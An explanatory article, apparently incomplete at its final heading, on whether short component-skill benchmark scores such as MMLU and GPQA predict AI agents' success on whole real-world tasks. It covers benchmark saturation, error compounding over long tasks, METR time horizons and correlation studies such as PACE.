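# Do component-skill benchmark scores predict how AI performs on whole real-world tasks?

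## What component-skill tests and whole-task tests measure

Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, can answer questions and write prose or code. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of marking the results. Many of the best-known benchmarks are component-skill tests, which use short, self-contained questions with known answers to test a single ability, such as knowledge of university subjects or reasoning about science. In a whole-task test, the model completes a piece of work from a brief and is graded on the finished result.

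Component-skill tests are quick to run and easy to mark. Whole-task tests take far more time and money, but they come closer to what an employer or a government wants to know before it relies on a model. So people routinely use component-skill scores as a guide to whole-task performance, and whether they are right to do so is an empirical question. Examiners of human candidates use the term "predictive validity" for how closely a test score tracks a later outcome that people care about. A university can measure it by comparing entrance marks with degree results.

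### Two exam questions and a tax file

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test now known as MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free online sources. One medical question describes a 33-year-old man with thyroid cancer who has low blood calcium after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several vessels in his neck to stop the bleeding. The test-taker must choose which of four named vessels, if damaged, would explain the findings.

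In the original procedure, the model receives up to five solved examples from the same subject, followed by the new question and the word "Answer". The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most likely one as the model's answer. The score is the percentage of answers that match the key, so random guessing scores about 25%.

GPQA, a "Google-proof" set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, appeared in November 2023. Most testers use only its Diamond subset of 198 questions. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, includes a typical item. The model must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime,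 which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state here. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. The model writes out its reasoning, which is not graded, and ends with a set phrase that names a letter. A one-line program then searches the text for that phrase.

Good questions of this sort are expensive to make. In an essay on an NYU site, one of GPQA's creators put the cost at about $120,000. An expert wrote each question, two other experts tried it, and then three skilled people from outside the field tried it with web access, spending more than 35 minutes on average. Diamond includes only the questions that both experts got right (or that one got right while the other made a clear mistake) and that at least two of the three outsiders got wrong.

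*DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, tests agents on whole tax jobs. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal. The agent gets a client's records and must investigate them, find problems the client may have overlooked, and produce tax work that someone could rely on. This sort of job takes a human preparer hours. Attempts are graded against a rubric, which is a list of things that good work must contain, and pass only if they earn at least 95% of it. The best model passes 10.8% of attempts. That figure is low partly because the pass mark is strict, since work that earns 94% of the rubric fails.

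A whole-task test requires more specification than an exam item, which needs only a question and an answer key. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) lists what the designer must fix in advance: the instruction, the starting files (spreadsheets, PDFs, code, sometimes whole folders), the tools and network access, the resource limits, the form of the deliverable down to its file path, and the scoring rules.

The bigger difference is how much work a person has done before the model starts. For the thyroid question, someone has already noticed that the patient is unwell, ordered the right blood tests, left out the irrelevant findings and guaranteed that one of four answers is correct. Nobody has done this work for the tax file, so the agent must work out which facts matter and whether there is a problem at all.

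### The ground in between

Most current tests lie somewhere between the thyroid question and the tax file. SWE-bench, the usual example, pairs real problem reports from software projects with the code changes that resolved them, and the model has to repair the code. It is an agent benchmark, meaning a fixed set of multi-step tasks in a software environment, usually with automatic grading. The model must find the faulty code itself, which no GPQA item requires, but it is given a description of the problem, and a program checks whether the repair works. Terminal-Bench, whose tasks an agent completes by typing commands into a computer's text terminal, also falls between the two extremes. The evaluation group METR measures a task's size by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

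Tests can differ from the exam format in more than length. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes classic reasoning benchmarks as text-only questions that experts can answer within hours and that are easy to grade. It recommends giving up at least one of these features. For example, a test could use a very large but precisely specified programming job, which is long but easy to grade, or a short story, which is fairly short but hard to grade.

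Larger tasks are also not always harder. Sun sorted 220 tasks into three layers (single abilities, composite workflows such as data analysis, and business scenarios in fields like finance and healthcare) and ran 27 model configurations once on each task. Every configuration did worst on the business scenarios, where the average pass rate was 18.5%. But most configurations did better on the composite workflows than on the single-ability tasks. The top scorer, Kimi K3, passed 71.7% of the composite tasks and 61.0% of the single-ability ones. The number of skills a task combines therefore does not alone explain why the business scenarios were hard.

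Epoch AI also gives a reason to keep the short tests even if whole tasks matter more. When an agent fails at a long task, the failure alone does not show why. Poor reasoning at some step is one possible cause, and a reasoning test can check for it separately.

### How the exams stopped separating models

When MMLU came out, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, scored 43.9%, and the three smaller versions did no better than chance. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the marks of people near the top of each real exam and educated guesses where they had no marks. Four years later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a score of 92.3% for o1-preview. By September 2026, the long results table in OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* had no row for MMLU.

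GPQA scores rose in the same way, but faster. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test appeared, compared with 70% for experts, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). In September 2024 OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 became the first model to beat them, with a score of about 77%. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. GPT-5.2 reached 92% in December 2025. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 96.3%, in the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

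The 65% expert score that Artificial Analysis prints beside its Diamond scores comes from the full set of questions before any filtering, according to the NYU essay. The figure rises to 74% if obvious slips don't count as disagreements. Diamond consists of questions that experts mostly got right, so the 31-point gap between a model's 96% on Diamond and the experts' 65% doesn't measure the model's lead on the same questions. The PhDs OpenAI recruited are the fairer comparison, and models passed them two years ago.

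A test is saturated when the models being compared score so close to the maximum that the remaining gaps mean little. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models for this reason. The top seventeen models on its list score between 92.4% and 95.5%, a gap of about six questions, although their prices differ more than thirtyfold. The standard error of a score is the typical amount it would shift by chance if the tester drew a fresh set of similar questions. Epoch AI puts it at two to three points for a range of models on GPQA Diamond. It is smaller near the maximum, about one and a half points for a model at 95%, but that is still half the gap between first and seventeenth place.

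Faulty questions also make high scores harder to interpret. In the NYU essay, GPQA's creator estimates that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are sound, probably towards the upper end. A model that has answered all the sound questions correctly can raise its score further only by guessing the question-writers' mistakes, which the benchmark was not meant to measure.

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models are tested. The 138 models on the full Vals AI list score from 27% to 95% on GPQA, which clearly separates the weakest from the strongest. Agent benchmarks saturate too. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, a 2026 report on a single model, gives a score of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench.

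### What people mean by "predict"

The claim that GPQA predicts real work might mean that models with higher GPQA scores will also do the work better (rank prediction). It might instead mean that a model's score indicates how often it will succeed at the work (level prediction), or only whether it has passed a threshold that matters for a decision, such as the success rate at which a firm would stop checking the model's output.

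Researchers usually report rank prediction as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. When one score is plotted against the other, a correlation of 1 means that all the models lie on a rising straight line, 0 means that there is no straight-line trend, and −1 means that they all lie on a falling straight line. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it equals 1 whenever both tests put them in the same order, however uneven the gaps between scores. The table below gives GPQA Diamond scores and scores on three coding benchmarks for five of the six models in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. It omits the sixth, Claude Opus 5, which ties with Claude Fable 5.1 on GPQA. All figures except those in the last row are percentages.

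| Model | GPQA Diamond | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 74.1 | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3 | 73.8 | 19.1 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 72.7 | 37.3 | 47.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7 | 67.4 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 69.9 | 44.5 | 53.5 |
| Rank correlation with GPQA | | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The rank correlation between GPQA and Terminal-Bench is based on each model's place on the two tests. Astra is first on both. Gemini is second on GPQA and fifth on Terminal-Bench, Sol is third and fourth, Fable 5.1 is fourth and second, and Fable 5 is fifth and third. The differences in place are 0, 3, 1, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 18. The standard formula multiplies that sum by 6, divides by n(n² − 1), which is 120 for five models, and subtracts the result from 1, giving 0.1. The model with the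 higher GPQA score also does better on Terminal-Bench in five of the ten possible pairs, the same rate expected by chance. The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is about −0.1.

With only five models, neither the DeepSWE column, which an advocate of GPQA might cite, nor the FrontierCode column, which a sceptic might cite, shows much. Removing Gemini 3.8 Flash raises the Terminal-Bench figure from 0.1 to 0.4. The GPQA scores span only 3.4 points, or about seven questions, so a fresh set of questions might well reorder the models. The example illustrates how saturation affects rank prediction among the strongest models, but it doesn't show whether GPQA scores would rank a wider range of models correctly.

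Component-skill scores can correlate perfectly with whole-task scores and still not show how often a model will succeed at whole tasks. FrontierScience, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in 2025, combines short-answer problems at the standard of the international science olympiads with research subtasks graded on a ten-point rubric, where seven points is a pass. GPT-5.2 had the highest score on both parts, with 77% on the short answers and 25% on the research subtasks. A laboratory could have used the short-answer scores to choose the best model for the research subtasks, but it would have been wrong to expect that model to pass about three in four of them.

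The reverse can also happen. All five models in the table score in the nineties on GPQA, and a guess of 49% on FrontierCode, chosen with hindsight, would have been off by less than six points for each of them. But some of the models rank in the opposite order on the two tests.

When a decision depends on whether a model clears a threshold, a test doesn't need to get the model's exact rank or level right, only which side of the threshold it is on. A crude test can do this when the model is far from the threshold. GPT-3 scored 26% on MMLU's college chemistry questions, about what guessing would produce. A model that fails those questions is very unlikely to manage a chemistry project, so no whole-task test was needed to rule GPT-3 out. High scores are much less useful for this kind of decision, because a model that passes may still fail at parts of the project that the questions didn't cover.

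Much of the disagreement over benchmarks comes from people using the same word for these different claims. GPT-3.5 scores 31% on GPQA, while the models that now do long jobs as agents score above 90%, so the test does track differences between generations of models. But GPT-6 Astra scores 96% on GPQA and has a pass rate of 4.8% on Surge AI's tax files, so a GPQA score is not a success rate at work. Neither comparison shows whether a model is above or below a threshold, which developers need to know when they use test scores in safety decisions.

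## Theory: how skill at the parts relates to success on the whole

Suppose a job consists of n steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of finishing the job is pⁿ. A model that is 99% accurate per step finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% accurate per step finishes it 90% of the time.

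The formula also gives the longest job, in steps, that a model can do at a chosen success rate, s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve pⁿ = s for n in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and get n = ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, that is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do jobs about ten times as long.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
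|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A small gain on a skill that a model has nearly mastered can therefore greatly improve its performance on long tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than a point to a test score, but it lengthens the tasks a model can complete by about the same factor as going from 90% to 99%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scores on short tests can level off while the length of the tasks models can complete keeps growing exponentially, as METR had found for software tasks.

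By the same arithmetic, models with similar test scores can differ greatly in how often they complete the whole job. The 99.9% model succeeds on the 100-step job more than twice as often as the 99% model. On a test as long as GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions each as hard as one step of the job, the weaker model would make two mistakes on average and the stronger one would usually make none. But about one time in five, the two would tie or the weaker one would score higher, and a few errors in the answer key would make the difference even harder to detect.

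Scores from a single try also don't show how consistent a model is. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues assembled 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The 86% is more relevant to work in which a model must make the same simple judgment correctly all day.

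The formula is harder to apply to real work because a GPQA question is not a step in a tax job, and nobody knows how many steps a tax job has. The best pass rate on Surge AI's tax files, 10.8%, would imply an accuracy of 95.6% per step if the job had 50 steps and 99.6% if it had 500. The formula shows how high scores and low pass rates can coexist, but we can't use it to predict the pass rate without a value for p from the job itself.

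### Accuracy in the middle of a job

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long task, using one that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. At each turn it is given one word, adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

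To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' record of earlier turns. With every earlier answer corrected, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes into the record. They attribute this to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors. Larger models were no less prone to this effect.

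Models that write out their reasoning before answering didn't have the problem, and they could do far more steps in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, while DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four without written reasoning. For models that do have the problem, exam scores overstate accuracy in long jobs, because the model starts afresh on each exam question.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a larger experiment with 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length, supports the general shape of pⁿ. Geometric decay, which pⁿ produces, fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task pairings. In the rest, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. Most models held up longest on the refchain family of tasks and declined fastest on the cipher family, so a p measured on one kind of work may be wrong for another.

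### The half-life model

Real jobs don't come divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures tasks by the minutes they would take a person. He assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each of those minutes. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The half-life is METR's 50% time horizon, the task length, in skilled-human time, at which METR estimates that the agent succeeds half the time.

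Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, because three stretches of work that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed 51% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest AI model Ord considered, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord thought the resulting ratio of 0.25 was close enough given the noise in the data. His curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own S-shaped curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

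Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much worse. In December 2025 METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The 50% horizon is very uncertain. METR gave a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. But even the bottom of that range would raise the ratio only to 0.25.

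In January 2026, after adding tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the model's 50% horizon to 320 minutes. Wikipedia's *METR* article gives 42 minutes for the 80% horizon, a ratio of 0.13. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of 0.10. The ratios for earlier models were also below 0.32, but closer to it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the ratios were between 0.17 and 0.25.

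### Why the half-life prediction fails

An agent can notice and fix its mistakes, which the simple model rules out. An agent that is 99% accurate per step and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes in time finishes the 100-step job 90% of the time, while an agent with the same accuracy that never checks its work finishes 37% of the time. Both would get the same score on a test of single steps.

Ord's assumption also fails if the failure rate changes during a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that allows for this. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it falls. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton interprets this to mean that people who survive the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, whereas agents make random errors throughout.

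In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because of the refit. But the refit didn't explain why the ratio of the two horizons was 0.09 for Opus 4.5. On a Weibull curve, this ratio is 0.32 raised to the power of one over the shape parameter, so a ratio of 0.09 requires a shape of about 0.48. The estimated shape for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other agents. Ord wrote that he was puzzled, and that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

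Steps can also differ in difficulty. Suppose that 99 steps of a task never fail and the remaining one succeeds 30% of the time. Average accuracy is 99.3%, so pⁿ gives a success rate of about 50% for the whole task, but the true rate is 30%. Extra training on the 99 easy steps can't raise that rate, and an exam that samples typical steps will mostly miss the hard one.

Whole tasks differ in the same way, even when they take people equally long. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 12 hours on 60% of tasks and 20 minutes on the other 40%. Its overall success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 18 minutes and 50% on tasks of about 3 hours 10 minutes, so the ratio of the two lengths would be 0.10. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but it appears to fall because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from the easier kind of task.

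Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits, any ratio of a quarter or less could come from failure rates that are constant within each task but differ between tasks. So the low ratio for Opus 4.5 doesn't prove that its failure rate falls as it works, and neither does a Weibull shape parameter below 1.

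Repeated runs of the same task help separate these explanations. An agent that succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each, in which case two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. Or it might always succeed on half of the tasks and never on the others, in which case both runs would succeed 50% of the time, averaged across tasks. GPT-5 was in between, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

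Zhao used the agreement between runs to estimate how failure rates change within a task, and found no clear sign of a decline for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seemed, if anything, to rise. These estimates rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as the independence of separate runs. In the newer data, they also depend on how METR obtained the human times.

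The differences between tasks may be very large. Moss (2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*) used a statistical model in which each task has its own difficulty as well as its length. For an AI model that a METR researcher took to be Opus 4.5, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but only about 5 minutes for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR built a similar statistical model and got far longer horizons, about twice METR's own figures for recent AI models. He suspected that Moss's estimate of the spread in difficulty included errors in the human completion times that METR had estimated rather than measured.

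Occasional failures on very easy tasks also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. This raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to more than 0.2.

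The best way to forecast success at work depends on why the ratio is low. Measuring single-step accuracy precisely would be very useful if the cause is small errors piling up over a long job. But if the cause is that an agent can reliably do some jobs and can't do others of the same length, a tester learns more by trying it on the particular kind of job.

### Skills that no exam question tests

In the pⁿ formula, a skill that no exam tests is one more number to multiply by. If an agent finds the documents it needs on only 40% of jobs, it can succeed on at most 40% of jobs, however well it answers questions about those documents.

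Whole tasks require some skills that exam questions don't test. One is finding the relevant facts, since the writer of an exam question has already found them. Two others are noticing errors and judging when the work is done. An agent preparing a tax return has to notice when a figure can't be right and decide whether the return is good enough to hand over, whereas a model taking MMLU only has to pick a letter.

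Kwa and colleagues saw some of this when they read transcripts of failed runs in early 2025. Models had become much better at using tools and adapting to mistakes, but they still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for information they hadn't been given.

METR's own tasks only partly test these skills. They are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. METR therefore advises treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

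An untested skill always limits how often a model succeeds, but it doesn't always make the ranking of models by exam score wrong. If models that score well on exams are also better at finding documents, their exam scores still rank them correctly. The ranking goes wrong when a model is strong on the exam and weak on the untested skill.

### Training towards the test

Training can weaken the link between a test score and the skill the test is meant to measure. Developers can produce practice questions in the same format as the public tests. A model that trains on thousands of four-option science questions may learn some science, but it may also learn how question-writers construct wrong options, which raises its score and is of no use in a laboratory. If every developer trains this way to the same extent, scores rise and the ranking of models stays the same, but a developer that does much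 more of it will have models that rank too high.

Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, so direct evidence is scarce. Tests with longer tasks have the same weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Because the task topics are public, a developer could raise its models' horizons by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally.

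It can be hard to tell whether a model was trained on a test's tasks. When METR left out its public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Training on the public tasks could cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems that reward step-by-step optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at in other tests. METR's analyst thought the scores looked legitimate and that the drop mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

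### If one broad ability drives everything

Under the pⁿ model, p can still predict how AI systems rank on whole jobs, even though it predicts their success rates poorly, because on jobs of the same length the system with the higher p always has the higher pⁿ.

Suppose also that a single broad ability determines how well a model does everything, including finding documents and catching its own errors. Then any test that measures this ability well will rank models correctly for any kind of work. An accountant could choose a model by its score on a physics quiz, even though the quiz doesn't resemble tax work. A tester could also predict a new model's pass rate on tax work from its quiz score, using a curve fitted to the quiz scores and tax pass rates of existing models.

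Researchers have extracted a general capability factor from benchmark scores, but how far it extends to whole jobs has to be measured. A benchmark score would fail to predict job performance if the benchmark were saturated, or if a developer raised a model's score without improving its other abilities.

Psychologists who study hiring have debated this question about people for decades. An employer can give applicants a short reasoning test of general ability, a test of job knowledge, or a work sample, in which they do part of the job. Researchers then compare the scores with later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. In their 1998 review, Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation with job performance of 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for general ability tests, so the ability tests predicted performance almost as well as the work samples did.

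Both figures include a correction for range restriction, the drop in a correlation when all the cases compared have similar scores. An employer that hires only high scorers can't see how low scorers would have done, so the correlation among its staff understates how well the test predicts performance across all applicants. The standard formula raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 if the applicants' scores were spread 1.5 times as widely as those of the people hired.

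In 2022 Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had corrected far too much for range restriction. Many of the studies had tested current employees who hadn't been selected with that test, so there was little restriction to correct for. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses what the lower estimates mean for employers.

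| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |

In Sackett's revised ranking of what predicts job performance, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same prepared questions, replaced work samples in first place. Some researchers reject the revision. They object that it makes almost no correction for range restriction in the underlying studies and ignores how complex the jobs were, and they think it therefore underrates general ability tests.

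If the revised figures are right, they weaken the idea that a test predicts job performance better the more it resembles the job. In those figures, work samples predict performance less well than job-knowledge tests, which are much closer to MMLU in form, and hardly better than general ability tests. General ability tests are themselves modest predictors, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in rated performance.

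Skill tests might predict performance on whole tasks better for AI models than for job applicants, because models differ far more in ability, and a wider spread of ability raises correlations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, are much further apart than any two people on a shortlist. On the other hand, a person who passes a law exam has usually also spent years learning to find documents, notice mistakes and finish what they start, whereas a developer can raise a model's exam score without training it in any of those skills.

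## Correlation studies: whether models that do well on skill tests also do well as agents

If one broad ability determines how well a model does on every task, the models that do best on one benchmark should also do best on the others, including agent benchmarks. Researchers can check this using published scores for the same models on many benchmarks.

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks in a set where every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 may be unreliable, though, because Epoch AI swaps the two figures at one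 point in its write-up and gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17.

### One scale for many benchmarks

This agreement led Epoch AI to build a general capability factor, a single number derived statistically from many benchmarks that accounts for most of the differences between models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index based on nearly 40 benchmarks. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. If the slope is 1, the expected score is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 88% for a model two units above.

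A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores. This places two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both of their tests. The index also keeps working after a benchmark saturates, because harder benchmarks still separate the models. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

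The index has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch AI points out that high correlations are expected because the index is made from those same scores.

In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto extracted a few common factors from the standard test scores of about 100 public models and used them to predict how models would do as agents. They reported that simple tests without any agent tasks could accurately predict the agent performance of models such as GPT-4.

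In its FAQ about the index, Epoch AI wrote that a five-point gain "appeared to roughly correspond to a doubling" of METR's time horizon when the index launched. It didn't specify whether this meant the 50% or the 80% horizon. This rule of thumb can't be exact for both, because the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon for the models of early 2025 but only about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6.

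According to Epoch AI, the leading models have gained 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the rule implies that horizons double about every 4.3 months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts made this way greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete inside AI companies.

### Predicting agent scores from a hundred short questions

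The correlations between benchmarks mix skill tests with agent benchmarks. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) separated them in *PACE* and asked whether short questions could replace four agent benchmarks. Two were SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multimodal, which includes images such as screenshots in its problem reports. The other two were SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests that expose a known bug, and GAIA, where it answers questions by browsing the web and using other tools.

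The researchers had scores for 14 models on these four benchmarks and on 19 skill tests, including MMLU and GPQA, with a total of about 59,700 questions. One SWE-bench Verified task costs about $1.19 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a question costs less than two cents on 16 of the 19 skill tests.

The procedure sets one model aside and treats its agent score as unknown. For each of the 59,700 questions, it calculates two measures. The first is how closely the other 13 models' results on that question follow their ranking on the agent benchmark. The second is how much the question contributes to the main patterns of difference between models across all the skill tests. The procedure then picks 100 questions, some by the first measure alone and the rest by the product of the two.

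Next, the program condenses each model's answers to these 100 questions into a few summary numbers and fits a linear regression that predicts an agent score from them. Agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so their scores are noisy. To keep the regression from fitting the noise, the program uses many versions of each agent score, calculated from random redraws of the tasks. Finally, it predicts the agent score of the model that was set aside from that model's answers. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 14 times, leaving out a different model each time. A variant of the method predicts which of two models will do better.

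| Agent benchmark | Mean error, in points | Rank correlation of predicted and actual scores | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Guessing would put half the pairs in the right order, so the short questions clearly contain information about agent performance. The small errors are weaker evidence, because a method can make small errors with almost no ability to rank the models. Song and colleagues also tried the lasso, a standard method that chooses the questions and fits the regression in one step. On SWE-bench Verified, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the actual scores, but its mean error was just 2.8 points because the models' scores on that benchmark are so close together.

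Choosing 100 questions from 59,700 using results from 13 models also risks picking questions that match the agent scores by chance. If every answer were a coin flip, about 175 questions would still split the 13 models perfectly, with all the stronger agents right and all the weaker ones wrong, or the reverse. Testing on a model that wasn't used to choose the questions protects against this, because a question that fits by luck won't help predict a new model's score. The lasso perfectly reproduced the SWE-bench Verified scores of the models it had seen, but its rank correlation fell to 0.15 on new ones. The rank correlation for PACE fell from 0.94 to 0.67, so most of what it had learned carried over.

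However, 11 of the 14 models had at least one relative from the same developer's family, so leaving one out usually still left a related model in the data. When the researchers set aside Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 remained. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be larger for a model with a different design or kind of training, and they recommend updating the set of models regularly.

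PACE also gives little support for using MMLU or GPQA scores as they stand. MMLU supplied almost half of the candidate questions, but the set chosen for SWT-Bench had none from MMLU or GPQA. It had 56 questions from a planning test and 44 from tests that involve images. For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 questions came from a test of visual puzzles and a test of understanding web pages, even though repairing the code requires no images.

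Song and colleagues explain that these visual questions best distinguish the leading models, whereas most of the models could already answer the coding questions. If so, the puzzles measure a model's general strength rather than a part of the job. Their scores would mislead if a developer improved its model's vision but not its coding, or trained it on similar puzzles. The results for smaller sets also suggest that the questions measure general strength, since the average rank correlation was 0.83 with only 25 questions, as high as with 100.

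PACE predicts scores on other benchmarks, which aren't the same as useful work. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, a 2026 study, cites a finding that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks had serious faults. Some let a trivial agent pass without the skill being tested, and others gave credit for wrong results. An accurate prediction of a score on one of these benchmarks would have the same faults as the score itself.

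### Why the link disappears among similar models

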